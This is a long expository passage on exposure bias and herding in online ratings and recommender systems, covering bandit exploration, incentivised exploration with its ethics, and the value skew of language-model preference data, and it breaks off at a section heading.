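On 31 October 2019, the games shop Steam began letting players write reviews in a pop-up box that didn't show the percentage of reviewers who recommended the game. Previously, they had to visit the game's store page, which displayed this figure. The change wasn't a randomised experiment, but Di Lizia (2024), in *Social Influence in Online Reviews*, compared reviews of 249 games by nearly 1.5 million people who wrote reviews both before and after it. A 10-point rise in the percentage recommending a game made the next review 5.4 percentage points more likely to be positive before the change, and 2.8 points more likely afterwards.

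The remaining 2.8 points aren't necessarily due to herding. People with similar tastes often review a game at about the same time, and many players had probably seen the average when they bought the game.

The influence on Steam came mostly from low averages, which led players to write more negative reviews. High averages didn't lead them to write more positive ones. After the update, a game with an average of 50% became about 13 points more likely to get a positive review, while a game with an average near 100% was no more likely to get one. In the experiment with planted votes, only praise had a lasting effect. A service therefore can't assume that positive and negative influence are equally strong on its own site, or that the stronger one is the same as elsewhere.

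The update also made reviewing easier, and the number of daily reviews tripled. Di Lizia concludes that a change in who wrote reviews doesn't explain the result, since the comparison covers only people who reviewed in both periods. But those people may have started to review games they would previously have ignored. A randomised test would give stronger evidence.

Steam kept the average on the store page, where buyers want it. Di Lizia estimates that buyers value one extra percentage point in that average as much as a price cut of $2.50. Removing popularity cues can also make people work harder. In the experiment by Hogg and Lerman, workers who saw vote counts opened fewer full stories without making worse recommendations. Showing the average to buyers and hiding it from reviewers avoids most of these problems, but it makes only the reviews more independent, because purchases still reflect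 the average that buyers saw. To learn from purchases, a service could hide the average from a small random group of shoppers and compare their choices with everyone else's.

A site can also hide a new item's score until enough people have judged it. Suppose 60% of people like a film and, once they can see its score, they follow the linear herding model with λ = 0.1. If the score is visible from the start, its typical error after 10,000 ratings is 23 percentage points. If the site hides the score from the first 50 raters, the typical error is 7 points when the score appears and about 6 after 10,000 ratings. Nearly all the information comes from those 50 people, so the site should keep their ratings separate. A delay doesn't help if the first raters are unusually keen, and it could leave viewers of an obscure film without a score for years.

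An app can also delay the response. On Piki, an app for discovering music, users must rate each 30-second clip before they can hear the next one, and some users had liked every song. In February 2021, the app began to unlock "dislike" after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that users then became pickier and more alike. The association between a new rating and the song's average rating from other people rose from 0.06 to 0.11 per standard deviation. The association with the user's own average on other songs was still much stronger, at about 0.28.

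Waiting times can distort answers too. On Piki, users must wait longer to like a song than to dislike it. In a randomised trial, Shahout and colleagues unlocked the like button after 3, 6 or 9 seconds. A longer wait reduced the share of likes, but many of the lost likes became super-likes, apparently because users who had already waited 9 seconds didn't mind waiting 3 more. To measure how many people like a song, a service that uses such timers should give every answer the same delay.

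Hiding the names of people who made a choice doesn't hide how many made it. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no increase in likes on posts that could embarrass the liker after X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing who had liked a post. This is evidence about fear of disapproval rather than social proof. The paper also points out that likes can still affect the ranking when users can't see them, so hiding a cue doesn't by itself stop a popularity feedback loop.

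Shuffling a list stops items from keeping an advantage from their position. If a site uses a new random order for each user, as Hogg and Lerman did for their control group, every story gets the same average visibility. Under their model, a story with twice the appeal then gets twice as many votes, so researchers can use votes to compare appeal without first estimating the effect of position. However, good stories spend much of their time where few people look.

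### The cost of random exposure

Shuffling can't help an item that isn't on the list. To learn about the whole catalogue, a service can reserve a small share of its showings for items drawn at random, with every item equally likely. The number of showings each item needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the item's click rate and m is the acceptable error, which the estimate will stay within 95% of the time. For a click rate of 5% and an error of 1 percentage point, n is about 1,825. A catalogue of 10,000 items then needs about 18 million random showings.

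Suppose a service has 10 million showings a day and reserves 1% of them for random recommendations. It would need six months to collect this much data, and tastes might change in the meantime. If its normal recommendations get clicks on 10% of showings and random ones on 5%, it would also lose about 900,000 clicks. The results would still be rough, since an item with an estimated rate of 5% could easily have a true rate of 4% or 6%. Halving the error would take four times as many showings.

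Many uses don't require an estimate for each item. If the service only needs the average click rate for each of 100 genres, 182,500 showings are enough, which it could collect in two days. It can also use a small random sample to check whether propensity weighting has corrected the main log.

The service can randomise one slot in each list instead of showing users a whole page of random items. Using a slot near the bottom disturbs users least but also provides the least information. Suppose only a fifth of users notice that slot, so that an item's click rate there is 1% instead of 5%. Estimating the rate with the same relative precision then takes about 9,500 showings instead of 1,825. Randomly swapping neighbouring items disturbs users even less. It shows how much position matters, because a change in demand can't have caused a random swap, but it provides no evidence about items outside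 the list.

Besides the usual positions, popularity cues, times and responses, the service should log which items could have appeared in each showing and each item's chance of appearing. If the service records every showing as a click or no click, this chance is the item's propensity. The service has the exact number when it makes the random draw, but an analyst may be unable to reconstruct it later.

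### Bandit methods

Uniform random exposure gives unpromising items as many showings as promising ones. Bandit methods waste fewer showings by adjusting what they show as results arrive.

The simplest method is ε-greedy, which usually shows the item that looks best and shows a random one with a small probability ε. Suppose ε is 10% and the random draw covers 100 items, including the current best. The best item then has a propensity of 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 90.1%, and each of the others has 0.1%. ε-greedy is easy to run, and its propensities are simple to log, but it keeps showing items that have already failed many times.

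Thompson sampling explores more where the evidence is weak. The service keeps a probability distribution over each item's possible click rates. Before each showing, it draws one rate from each distribution and shows the item with the highest draw. Suppose song A has 50 clicks from 1,000 showings and song B has 20 from 500. B's observed rate is lower, but it could still be the better song, so it wins the draw about one time in five. If A reaches 500 clicks from 10,000 showings and B reaches 200 from 5,000, B wins only about once in 400 draws. To log each item's propensity (its probability of being shown), the service can repeat the draw many times before each showing and count how often each item wins.

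Dropping the least-clicked items early can greatly reduce the number of showings required. Suppose the service shows each of its 10,000 items 100 times and drops the half with the fewest clicks. In each later round, it doubles the showings per item and again drops half the items. Each round uses 1 million showings. By the end of the fifth round, the 625 items shown in that round have each had 3,100 showings, well over the 1,825 required. The five rounds use 5 million showings instead of 18 million.

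The service learns much less about the items it dropped early. Half the items in the catalogue have been shown only 100 times each, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points around a 5% click rate. Some of those items were unlucky. An item with a true rate of 7% has a 16% chance of getting fewer than five clicks from its first 100 showings, and may then never be shown again.

Dropping items after unlucky early results also makes simple averages too low. Suppose half of all listeners like a song. The service plays it to two people, drops it if neither likes it, and otherwise plays it to two more. Over many reruns, neither of the first two listeners likes the song a quarter of the time, and its approval stays at 0%. One likes it half the time, and its final approval averages 50%. Both like it in the remaining quarter, and its final approval averages 75%. The overall average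 is about 44%, below the true 50%, because the service stops collecting the data that could correct the worst underestimates.

Changes over time can cause errors even if the service drops nothing. Suppose songs A and B are equally good, but people click on everything half as often in the second week because they are on holiday. After a close first week, the bandit happens to favour B:

| | First week | Second week | Overall click rate |
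|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 50 clicks from 500 showings | 5 clicks from 100 showings | 9.2% |
| Song B | 50 clicks from 500 showings | 45 clicks from 900 showings | 6.8% |

B looks worse only because the bandit showed it more during the holidays. Dividing each click by the song's propensity in that week corrects the error. A gets (50/0.5 + 5/0.1)/2,000 = 7.5%, and B gets (50/0.5 + 45/0.9)/2,000 = 7.5%.

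Like any propensity weighting, this correction needs propensities well above zero. A service that wants to reuse its data should therefore set a minimum probability of showing each item, or choose a small share of showings uniformly at random instead of with the bandit. Neither measure removes influence distortion. If play counts are visible, a song that is shown more often early on also gets a higher count, which attracts extra clicks, and the bandit treats those clicks as evidence that the song is good.

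### Which exposures teach most

A learner can also save showings by choosing exposures that tell it something new. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it*, study this with a model of a consumer who learns her own tastes. She tries bundles of goods, notices how much she enjoys each bundle as a whole, and uses linear regression to estimate the value of each good:

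enjoyment = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + random noise.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two goods in the bundle, β₁ and β₂ are their values to her, and α is a baseline she already knows.

Suppose a listener has heard 90 playlists that mix jazz and pop, 10 with only jazz and 10 with only pop. Counting how often each genre appeared, and how often they appeared together, gives the information matrix

[[100, 90], [90, 100]].

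The matrix's two eigenvalues are 100 + 90 = 190 units of information about the two genres together and 100 − 90 = 10 units about the contrast between them. The variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to its information, so the listener knows far more precisely how much she enjoys a mixture of the genres than which one she prefers. Ten more units about the contrast would halve the variance of that estimate without affecting what she knows about the mixture, whereas ten more units about the mixture would reduce its variance by only 5%.

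She could listen to ten more jazz-only playlists and ten more pop-only ones. That would raise the information about the contrast from 10 to 20, and about the mixture from 190 to 200. Twenty more mixed playlists would leave the information about the contrast at 10, however much she enjoyed them.

Della Lena and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a provider who doesn't know what the consumer likes or what mistakes she makes. He slows her learning most by repeating the combination that already dominates her history, which often means the most popular goods. He speeds up the next step of her learning most by offering the combination she has the least information about. That combination can include negative amounts, meaning less of a good than usual. A film service can't show negative amounts, but it can favour films that rarely appear with the popular ones. In the long run,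 the consumer's total error is smallest if she tries each good alone and equally often.

The listener learns nothing on average from some bundles. Suppose she overestimates how much she will enjoy jazz by 1 and underestimates pop by 1. She will enjoy a playlist with equal amounts of both about as much as she expects, so she has no reason to correct either mistake.

The learner in this model is the consumer, not the platform, and the results are theoretical. They assume that tastes are stable and that enjoyment adds up across goods. The same arithmetic would apply to a recommender that fits the same regression to ratings of whole playlists, but one that records a separate response to each song already has much of the information about the contrast.

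The variety that users enjoy can therefore differ from the variation that a learner needs. A playlist that mixes ten genres in the same proportions every day is varied, but its ratings won't show which genre people like. Changing the proportions at random would show more, even if some playlists were duller. A service that measures only how many genres each user hears can't distinguish fixed proportions from random ones.

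The order of exposure can also affect how many followers a creator gains. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) models a new platform on which all users agree about the quality of its creators. Each user follows the first creator she sees, and later follows another only if that one is better. A weak creator can therefore gain followers just by appearing first. To balance this advantage across creators, Jaoua and colleagues divide users into equal groups and show each group a different ordered pair of creators, so that every pair appears in both orders. With three creators and one user in each of the six groups, the best creator gets 4 followers, the next gets 3 and the worst gets 2.

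In simulations that began with the paired start and continued with ordinary recommendations, each creator ranked at least as high as their quality deserved in at least 80% of runs. Without the paired start, that figure was as low as 57% for some creators. The benefit was smaller on platforms where popularity was already badly skewed.

The method needs many users when the catalogue is large, because 10,000 creators form about 100 million ordered pairs. It needs even more if users make mistakes. If they judge correctly 90% of the time, a formula from Jaoua and colleagues requires 22 people per ordered pair to give the better creator a 95% chance of getting more followers. At 70% accuracy, it requires 266. The method also assumes that everyone has the same taste, so it suits instructional videos better than music.

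### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Luo and colleagues found that a very small change in exposure can have large effects on a real service. In their experiment, one of China's largest short-video platforms promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, and the platform randomly assigned 10% of users to the treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of the reminders until one appeared in their feed. Each user got at most one boosted reminder, but the average user receives about 400 videos a day.

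Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Yet during the campaign, the treatment group as a whole spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall.

After the campaign, overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, and then the difference was no longer statistically detectable. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The boost made no detectable difference to people who didn't use the app at night during the campaign, or to time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't control.

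Among users who saw a reminder because of the experiment, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% of the average for all users. Many users rarely open the app at night. Those who saw a reminder probably used it more at night to begin with, so the increase relative to their own habits was likely smaller.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The reminders produced new evidence of this interest, and the recommender changed what it showed them in response. This explanation, which they call forced exploration, would explain why the effect continued after the boost ended.

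In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group. The share about anime was 2.5% higher, and the share about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most.

Novelty alone doesn't easily explain these changes, because it should have worn off and mostly affected the reminders themselves. The reminders may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of videos shown to users that they watched. That share rose in almost every category, and the increase wasn't clearly related to a category's links with celebrity content. They conclude that advertising is unlikely to be the main cause, but they can't rule out that the reminders made people like the whole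 platform more. The lack of any effect on live streams counts against that explanation.

Other evidence fits forced exploration less well. The share of celebrity videos was only 0.6% higher after the campaign, much less than the rise for games, although the recommender had supposedly undersupplied celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

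Habit is another possible explanation, since some people may have started staying up later during the campaign and kept doing so. The recommender uses the time of day, so if people watch more games and anime at night, extra night-time viewing would change their feeds even if the recommender learned nothing new about their tastes. Habit would also fit with late-night use staying higher after the effect on overall use had faded. Luo and colleagues saw the feeds but not the recommender's updates, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the boost had lasting effects than that forced exploration caused them.

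The estimates may understate the effect because the platform trained its recommender on data from both groups. A service that tests exploration can reduce this problem by training a separate model for each group, although each model then has less data.

Even if the recommender learned what people would watch at 3 a.m., that wasn't evidence about what was good for them. The campaign was supposed to help people sleep, but it kept them watching. Luo and colleagues measured viewing time, not sleep or well-being. A service that judged this exploration only by its effect on viewing would have called it a success.

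### Public data with random exposure

Researchers without their own platform can sometimes use public data from services that randomised what people saw. One example is the Upworthy archive of headline tests, though it reports total clicks for each headline rather than individual users' tastes. Another is the survey of randomly selected items discussed earlier, which showed how people choose what to rate.

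The Piki data link individual users to songs and record which algorithm chose each song. Users can't search for songs or skip a rating, so they have little control over which songs they rate. Shahout and colleagues found that chance differences in how often the personalised algorithms recommended a song could noticeably change its estimated quality.

In the Piki data, the label "random" refers to algorithms that ignore the individual user's history, including one that recommends the most popular songs to everyone. Exposure from that algorithm isn't random, so an analyst should separate it from the algorithm that draws songs at random, which covers only a small set of songs.

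Random exposure also doesn't remove differences between raters. Suppose some Piki users like 90% of the songs they hear and others like 30%. A song with five ratings can score well just because it was shown to generous users. With hundreds of raters these differences largely cancel out, but most songs on Piki have far fewer. Comparing each rating with the same user's average rating for other songs reduces the problem. Some users receive small payments for rating and may answer at random to finish sooner, which would make good and bad songs look more alike than they are.

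## Getting people to try less popular options when they choose freely

Unlike a video platform, which can insert an unfamiliar clip into a user's feed, a restaurant guide can't make anyone eat at an unfamiliar restaurant. A diner who tries an unknown place takes the whole risk of a bad meal, while everyone who later reads about it benefits. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour et al., 2015) describes how each person wants to choose what looks best now but would like the people before her to have experimented. As a result, too few people try unknown options, and a system that learns from their choices may never identify the good ones.

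Bandit methods assume that the platform decides which options users try. A platform that can only advise has to make its advice worth following. Incentivised exploration is the study of how to do this.

### Advice worth following

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, showed that a platform can get people to try more options by withholding some results. Their idea works in a simple case with two restaurants, A and B, and diners who share the same taste. A meal at A is worth 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so 0.5 on average. A meal at B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so 0.4 on average. Quality never changes, so one visit reveals it. Diners know these odds and their own place in the queue, but only the platform sees how earlier meals turned out.

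The first diner goes to A. If the platform tells diners nothing, everyone else goes there too. If it publishes every result, the second diner tries B only when A turns out to be bad, because B's 0.4 is better than a bad A's 0.2 but worse than a good A's 0.8. When A is good, which is half the time, nobody ever tries B.

Now suppose the platform gives the second diner only a recommendation. It recommends B whenever A was bad, and with probability x when A was good. She can't tell which has happened, so she weighs the two possibilities. Her expected gain from following a recommendation of B instead of going to A is

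0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) − 0.5 × x × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1 − 0.2x.

This is at least zero as long as x is at most one half. When x is one half, the second diner tries B in 50% + 25% = 75% of cases, compared with 50% under full disclosure.

The third diner can test B in the remaining 25% of cases. The platform recommends B to her if the second diner found it to be good or if nobody has tried it yet. She follows the advice because the cases in which B is known to be good add 0.18 to her expected gain, while the cases in which she has to test it subtract only 0.10. After her visit, someone has tried B no matter how good A was, and the platform can send everyone else to the better restaurant.

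| Average value of the meal | Nothing disclosed | Everything disclosed | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second diner | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Third diner | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Each later diner | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Compared with full disclosure, the second and third diners lose a combined 0.18, and each later diner gains 0.04, so the recommendations increase total value when there are at least eight diners.

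Kremer and colleagues prove that, with two options of fixed quality, the platform needs only a limited number of people to take this risk, however many arrive later. In the restaurant example, the total expected loss from testing B is 0.1, the difference between the two averages (0.5 − 0.4). Once the platform knows something about B, the expected benefit of its advice to a single diner is greater than this loss, so it can soon finish testing.

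Advice can't work if even A's lowest possible value is higher than B's average. If A were worth either 0.45 or 0.55, and B averaged 0.4, every diner would know that all earlier diners had gone to A, and no recommendation could persuade her to be the first to try B.

Persuasion is easiest when people don't know their place in the queue. If 1,000 diners each think they could be anywhere in it, the risk of being the one who tests B is tiny compared with the benefit of advice based on other people's tests. Kremer and colleagues show that the platform can then do as well as if it could decide where each person goes. Drivers using a navigation app are an intermediate case, since they may know only whether they are travelling before, during or after rush hour.

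Real meals vary from one visit to the next, so a platform needs several reports on each restaurant. Mansour and Slivkins show how to convert any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations people have reason to follow. The conversion multiplies the algorithm's regret (the total value lost by not always choosing the best option) by at most a constant. However, Slivkins warns in his textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that such constants can be arbitrarily large, depending on what people believe at the start. In *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (2022), Hu, Ngo and colleagues extend the theory to large sets of related options. They prove that people have reason to follow Thompson sampling once the platform has enough initial samples of each basic option, and they design a way to collect those samples.

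A learner shouldn't treat the extra visits to B as a preference for B, because diners went there on the platform's advice. The learner should instead use how much they enjoyed the meal. As with random exposure, the platform should log the probability of each recommendation.

### Over-recommending new products

One viewing is rarely enough to show how good a film is. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study a platform that learns about a new product gradually and sometimes recommends it before there is evidence that it is good. Their simplest example has an early group of viewers and a later one.

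Suppose a platform has 100 new films, of which 40 are good. A good film is worth 1 to a viewer and a bad one is worth 0, and watching either takes time worth 0.5, so nobody would watch a film picked at random. The platform's own research identifies 20 of the good films. It recommends these to everyone, and recommends each of the other 80 to a random half of viewers. Each viewer gets about 60 recommendations, including the 20 confirmed good films and about 10 others that are good. About half of the recommended films are therefore good, which is just enough to make up for the time spent watching them. If the platform recommended any more of the unconfirmed films, viewers would do better to ignore all its recommendations.

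With honest advice, each early viewer would have gained 20 × 0.5 = 10 from the 20 confirmed films alone, but with over-recommending they only break even. If the chance of confirming a good film equals the share of viewers who watch it, the platform discovers ten more good films, which are together worth 5 to each later viewer. Over-recommending therefore raises the total only if later viewers outnumber early ones by more than two to one.

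In the full model, viewers arrive continuously and can't see what earlier viewers did. The largest share of them to whom the platform can recommend an unconfirmed film is

(1 − c)(p₀ − p) / ((1 − p₀)(c − p)),

where c is the cost of watching, p₀ is the initial probability that the film is good, and p is the platform's current estimate after a period without good news. With c = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.4, the share is zero on the day of release, 28% when the estimate has fallen to 0.35, and 42% when it has fallen to 0.3.

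The platform can recommend a film more widely even as its own opinion of the film gets worse, because viewers give later recommendations more credit. They know that a recommendation on the first day can't be based on anyone's experience, but a later one could be. The platform should therefore start with very few recommendations, increase them gradually, and stop when the film looks too unpromising to be worth testing.

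For all this, the platform needs a source of information other than the viewers it is trying to persuade. Without one, Che and Hörner find that the platform has no credibility and nobody with an unfavourable first impression ever tries the product. Their example is the music service Pandora, which employs musicologists to classify songs. Their work replaces some of the testing by listeners and makes the service's recommendations more believable. Fans who would try a new product anyway have a similar effect.

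Learning also depends on whether recommendations are private. A platform can privately recommend a film to a quarter of its viewers, but everyone sees a public rating. Che and Hörner show that a platform that recommends publicly has to start promoting a product not yet known to be good at a random time, so that people can't tell whether it has received good news. Learning is then slower on average, and viewers are worse off, than with private recommendations.

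A platform has much less reason to over-recommend when it knows little about its users or when they can wait for others to go first. Che and Hörner report that the platform should tell the truth if viewers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it can't observe them. According to Microsoft's *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, the abstract of a talk by Hörner, honesty may also be best if people choose when to ask for advice.

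### Showing people part of the record

People may distrust even a good recommendation if it comes without supporting data. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the platform instead show each person the real choices and ratings of only some earlier users. The platform decides in advance whose data each person will see, so it can't select reviews that favour a particular option. Whenever people see someone's choice, they also see everything that person saw, so they don't have to guess at hidden reasons for it.

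The simplest design divides early users into separate groups. Each member sees only the earlier results from her own group, and everyone who arrives after the groups finish sees all the data. This design resembles the suggestion to hide the first buyers' choices until all of them have chosen, but here people also see how the choices turned out.

Suppose 60% of people like restaurant A and 65% like B. Diners choose the restaurant with the higher observed approval, assume 50% approval for one nobody has tried, and choose A in a tie. If every diner sees all earlier results, someone tries B only once the dislikes for A outnumber the likes. There is a one-in-three chance that this never happens and every diner chooses A.

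If the platform instead divides the first 100 diners into 50 pairs, the second member of a pair tries B whenever the first dislikes A, which happens in 40% of pairs. B then gets 20 tries on average, and the chance that it gets none is less than one in a billion. Every diner still chooses what looks best to her, but some try B because their partners happened to dislike A.

Twenty tries are still far too few to tell 65% from 60%. About 10,000 early diners would give a reliable answer, but that would be wasteful if B were obviously better or worse. Immorlica and colleagues therefore add intermediate groups, each of which sees the results of several earlier groups. People in these intermediate groups keep testing both options when the results are close and settle on the better one when they aren't.

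This greatly reduces the loss in large populations. With T users, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) under the simple design and roughly as √T under the best design, which matches the best rate for a platform that can dictate choices. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best design reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

The model allows people to be optimistic, pessimistic or inconsistent, as long as their estimates stay close to the observed averages once they have enough data. It also requires them to keep a reasonably open mind about untried options. If diners assume that any restaurant without reviews is terrible, dividing them into groups won't help. It also won't help much if they can easily read the other groups' results elsewhere, although the design still works if a few results leak.

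### Payments and discounts

A discount can persuade someone to try B without any secrecy. In the restaurant example, a platform that publishes A's result pays nothing when A is bad but must pay the second diner 0.4 to try B when A is good, for an average cost of 0.2. If the platform keeps A's result secret, paying her 0.1 each time is enough to make her willing to try B, so publishing the result doubles the average cost. The 0.4 payment could still be worthwhile, because testing B when A is good raises the average value for each later diner from 0.8 to 0.88. Five later diners would together gain 0.4, which equals the payment.

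Kremer and colleagues conclude that, in their model, a platform with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second person. She is the hardest to persuade because the platform has the least information to offer her. As the platform learns more, it can persuade later people more easily without money.

Che and Hörner observe that platforms rarely pay people to try films, songs or news. Someone can play a film for the money without watching it, and payment can attract an unrepresentative group of reviewers. The exceptions Che and Hörner mention are limited in scope. Amazon's Vine programme gives free products to selected reviewers, and the restaurant site LaFourchette has offered discounts to verified diners who book through the site and write a review.

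A platform that does offer discounts should log who received them, so that a learner doesn't mistake the extra choices for a preference.

### When the assumptions fail

The 75% result depends on diners having exactly the beliefs that the platform expects. If they think B is good with probability 0.35 instead of 0.4, a recommendation with x = 0.5 is no longer worth following. The second diner then always goes to A, even when A is bad, so the scheme works worse than publishing everything. A cautious platform could choose x = 0.25. The second diner would then try B only 62.5% of the time, but the advice would still be worth following if she thought B was good with a probability as low as 0.32.

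The diner must also trust the platform to keep to its rule. With a thousand diners waiting, the platform has an incentive to recommend B every time and finish the test immediately. But a recommendation that never changes contains no information, and a diner who suspects this will go to A. Che and Hörner argue that a platform can earn trust through its reputation, for example by limiting the number of titles it recommends. They acknowledge that a platform paid by advertisers may want to recommend too much, though doing so risks losing users.

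Diners often know things that the platform doesn't, for example from a friend who has eaten at A. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) drops the usual assumptions that the platform knows what users know, that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and that people follow advice when they are indifferent. It assumes only that people avoid an option if another is at least as good in every situation they consider possible and better in some.

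Chakarov and colleagues give an example in which each user has a 50% chance of having privately seen all the earlier results, and the platform can't tell who has. When A is good, informed users will refuse to try B. A platform that gives only advice every user would want to follow can therefore never recommend B, and the average loss per person never disappears. They prove that the platform can succeed if it also gives advice that some users will ignore. It keeps recommending B until an uninformed user tries it, which doesn't take long on average.

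If every user sees the earlier results, no message works in this example. When A is good, nobody has a reason to test B.

Exploration can also fail when people are unsure which theory of the options is right. In an example from Chakarov and colleagues, either option 1 is worth 0.5 and option 2 is worth nothing, or the reverse. Option 3 is worth 0.25 or 0.55, with equal probability. A cautious person can reasonably choose option 3, since either of the others might be worthless. If everyone does this and option 3 turns out to be worth 0.25, they will keep missing an option worth twice as much. The platform could solve the problem if people followed any reasonable advice, but not if they insist on choosing for themselves.

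The same paper proves that even slight inertia can prevent exploration. A platform may be able to get people to explore when they always take the better option, yet fail when they ignore small differences in expected value. These results come from specially constructed examples in which an option always gives the same reward, and they don't show how often real platforms face such problems.

There is little evidence from real users. Kremer and colleagues and Che and Hörner derive their policies mathematically and don't test them on users. Immorlica and colleagues add a small numerical study of their early groups. They also cite experiments in which simple rules predicted how people learn from others in some settings, which supports their model of behaviour but doesn't test their policy. The sleep-reminder experiment showed that extra exposure can have lasting effects, but the platform controlled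 the feed, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to follow advice.

The best real example is an anecdote from Kremer and colleagues, who report that the president of the navigation app Waze said the app sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route. This shows that at least one platform has used its customers to explore. It doesn't show that the drivers would have agreed if they had understood the policy, or that the benefits outweighed their delays. A proper test would randomly assign users to full disclosure, partial disclosure or discounts, then measure what they tried, how satisfied they were and whether they still trusted the advice.

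### Withholding information from the people who bear the cost

The obvious objection is that the platform knowingly gives some people bad advice. In a quarter of cases, it sends the second diner to B despite knowing that A is good, so her meal is worth 0.4 on average instead of 0.8. In *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, Hörner acknowledges that some users will get terrible recommendations for the benefit of others. He says firms should try to subsidise these users, and warns that people who realise they are "guinea pigs" will become wary of the service.

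If 1,000 diners chose a policy before they knew their places in the queue, they would all prefer the recommendation scheme to full disclosure, because the average meal is worth about 0.70 under the scheme and 0.66 under full disclosure. This defence of the scheme is more persuasive than saying that the second diner still does as well on average as she would have done without the platform. That defence is weak because the platform has information that would raise her average from 0.5 to 0.6.

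That argument depends on people sharing the testing fairly. A regular user of a restaurant guide may test one restaurant and benefit from other people's tests of fifty others. But Che and Hörner find that if enough users follow recommendations without question, the best policy begins by recommending the new product to everyone. Sophisticated users ignore this advice, so the trusting users take the early risks. This can be unfair to them even if the policy maximises total welfare.

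Whether it is acceptable to withhold information also depends on the stakes. Immorlica and colleagues consider small decisions, such as choosing a film or a restaurant. Kremer and colleagues mention a much harder case. An Israeli court ordered the government to publish the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The differences were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations in Israel almost stopped. Publishing weak evidence can end useful learning, yet few people would accept a hospital hiding its results from parents so that surgeons could get more practice.

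For small decisions, a platform can at least publish its general policy. Doing so does not weaken the scheme in the models of recommendations, which already assume that users know the rule and still find the advice worth following. Labelling each individual test would undermine the scheme, because the second diner would refuse to go to B when A was good. A platform that wants to label tests can pay people to take part or ask for volunteers, but a learner would have to correct for any difference between the volunteers' tastes and everyone else's.

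## Preference data for language models and choices made by AI agents

Developers of language models also depend on choice data. An annotator reads a prompt and a candidate set, usually two to four answers, and picks the best one. The logit rule can turn many such picks into two kinds of score. A reward model scores single answers, and developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. A leaderboard scores whole models by how often people prefer their answers and how strong their opponents were.

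Choices can become concentrated at several points in this process. Annotators who see other people's votes may follow them, which is herding. Annotators who see a model's suggestions may all follow that model, which is close to herding. The candidate set may contain only one kind of answer, so everyone picks that kind. A leaderboard may also collect far more votes on some models than on others. The last two problems are forms of unequal exposure, not herding, and they can produce a lopsided log even if every annotator judges alone.

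### Answers that never reach the annotator

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some users would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 40% prefer the religious reply. If every set of candidate replies includes a secular one but only 15% include a religious one, then 0.4 × 0.15 = 6% of the chosen replies will be religious. A language model trained only on the chosen replies would learn that few people want religious ones. A reward model could do better, because 40% of annotators pick the religious reply when they see both, but it would have few such comparisons to learn from. If no set included a religious reply, the data would contain no evidence of the preference.

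Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how far real models fall short of what people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, one balanced and two from opposite ends of a scale of values. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

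The analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. A traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. Each person's score on a scale was the average of their choices, excluding default answers. In every country, scores clustered around the balanced position, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

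The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of human preference scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales. Since a single unusual model could set those minimums, human preferences may match any one model less well than this figure suggests. The models' scores leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models leaned towards traditional and survival values.

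### Negatively correlated sampling

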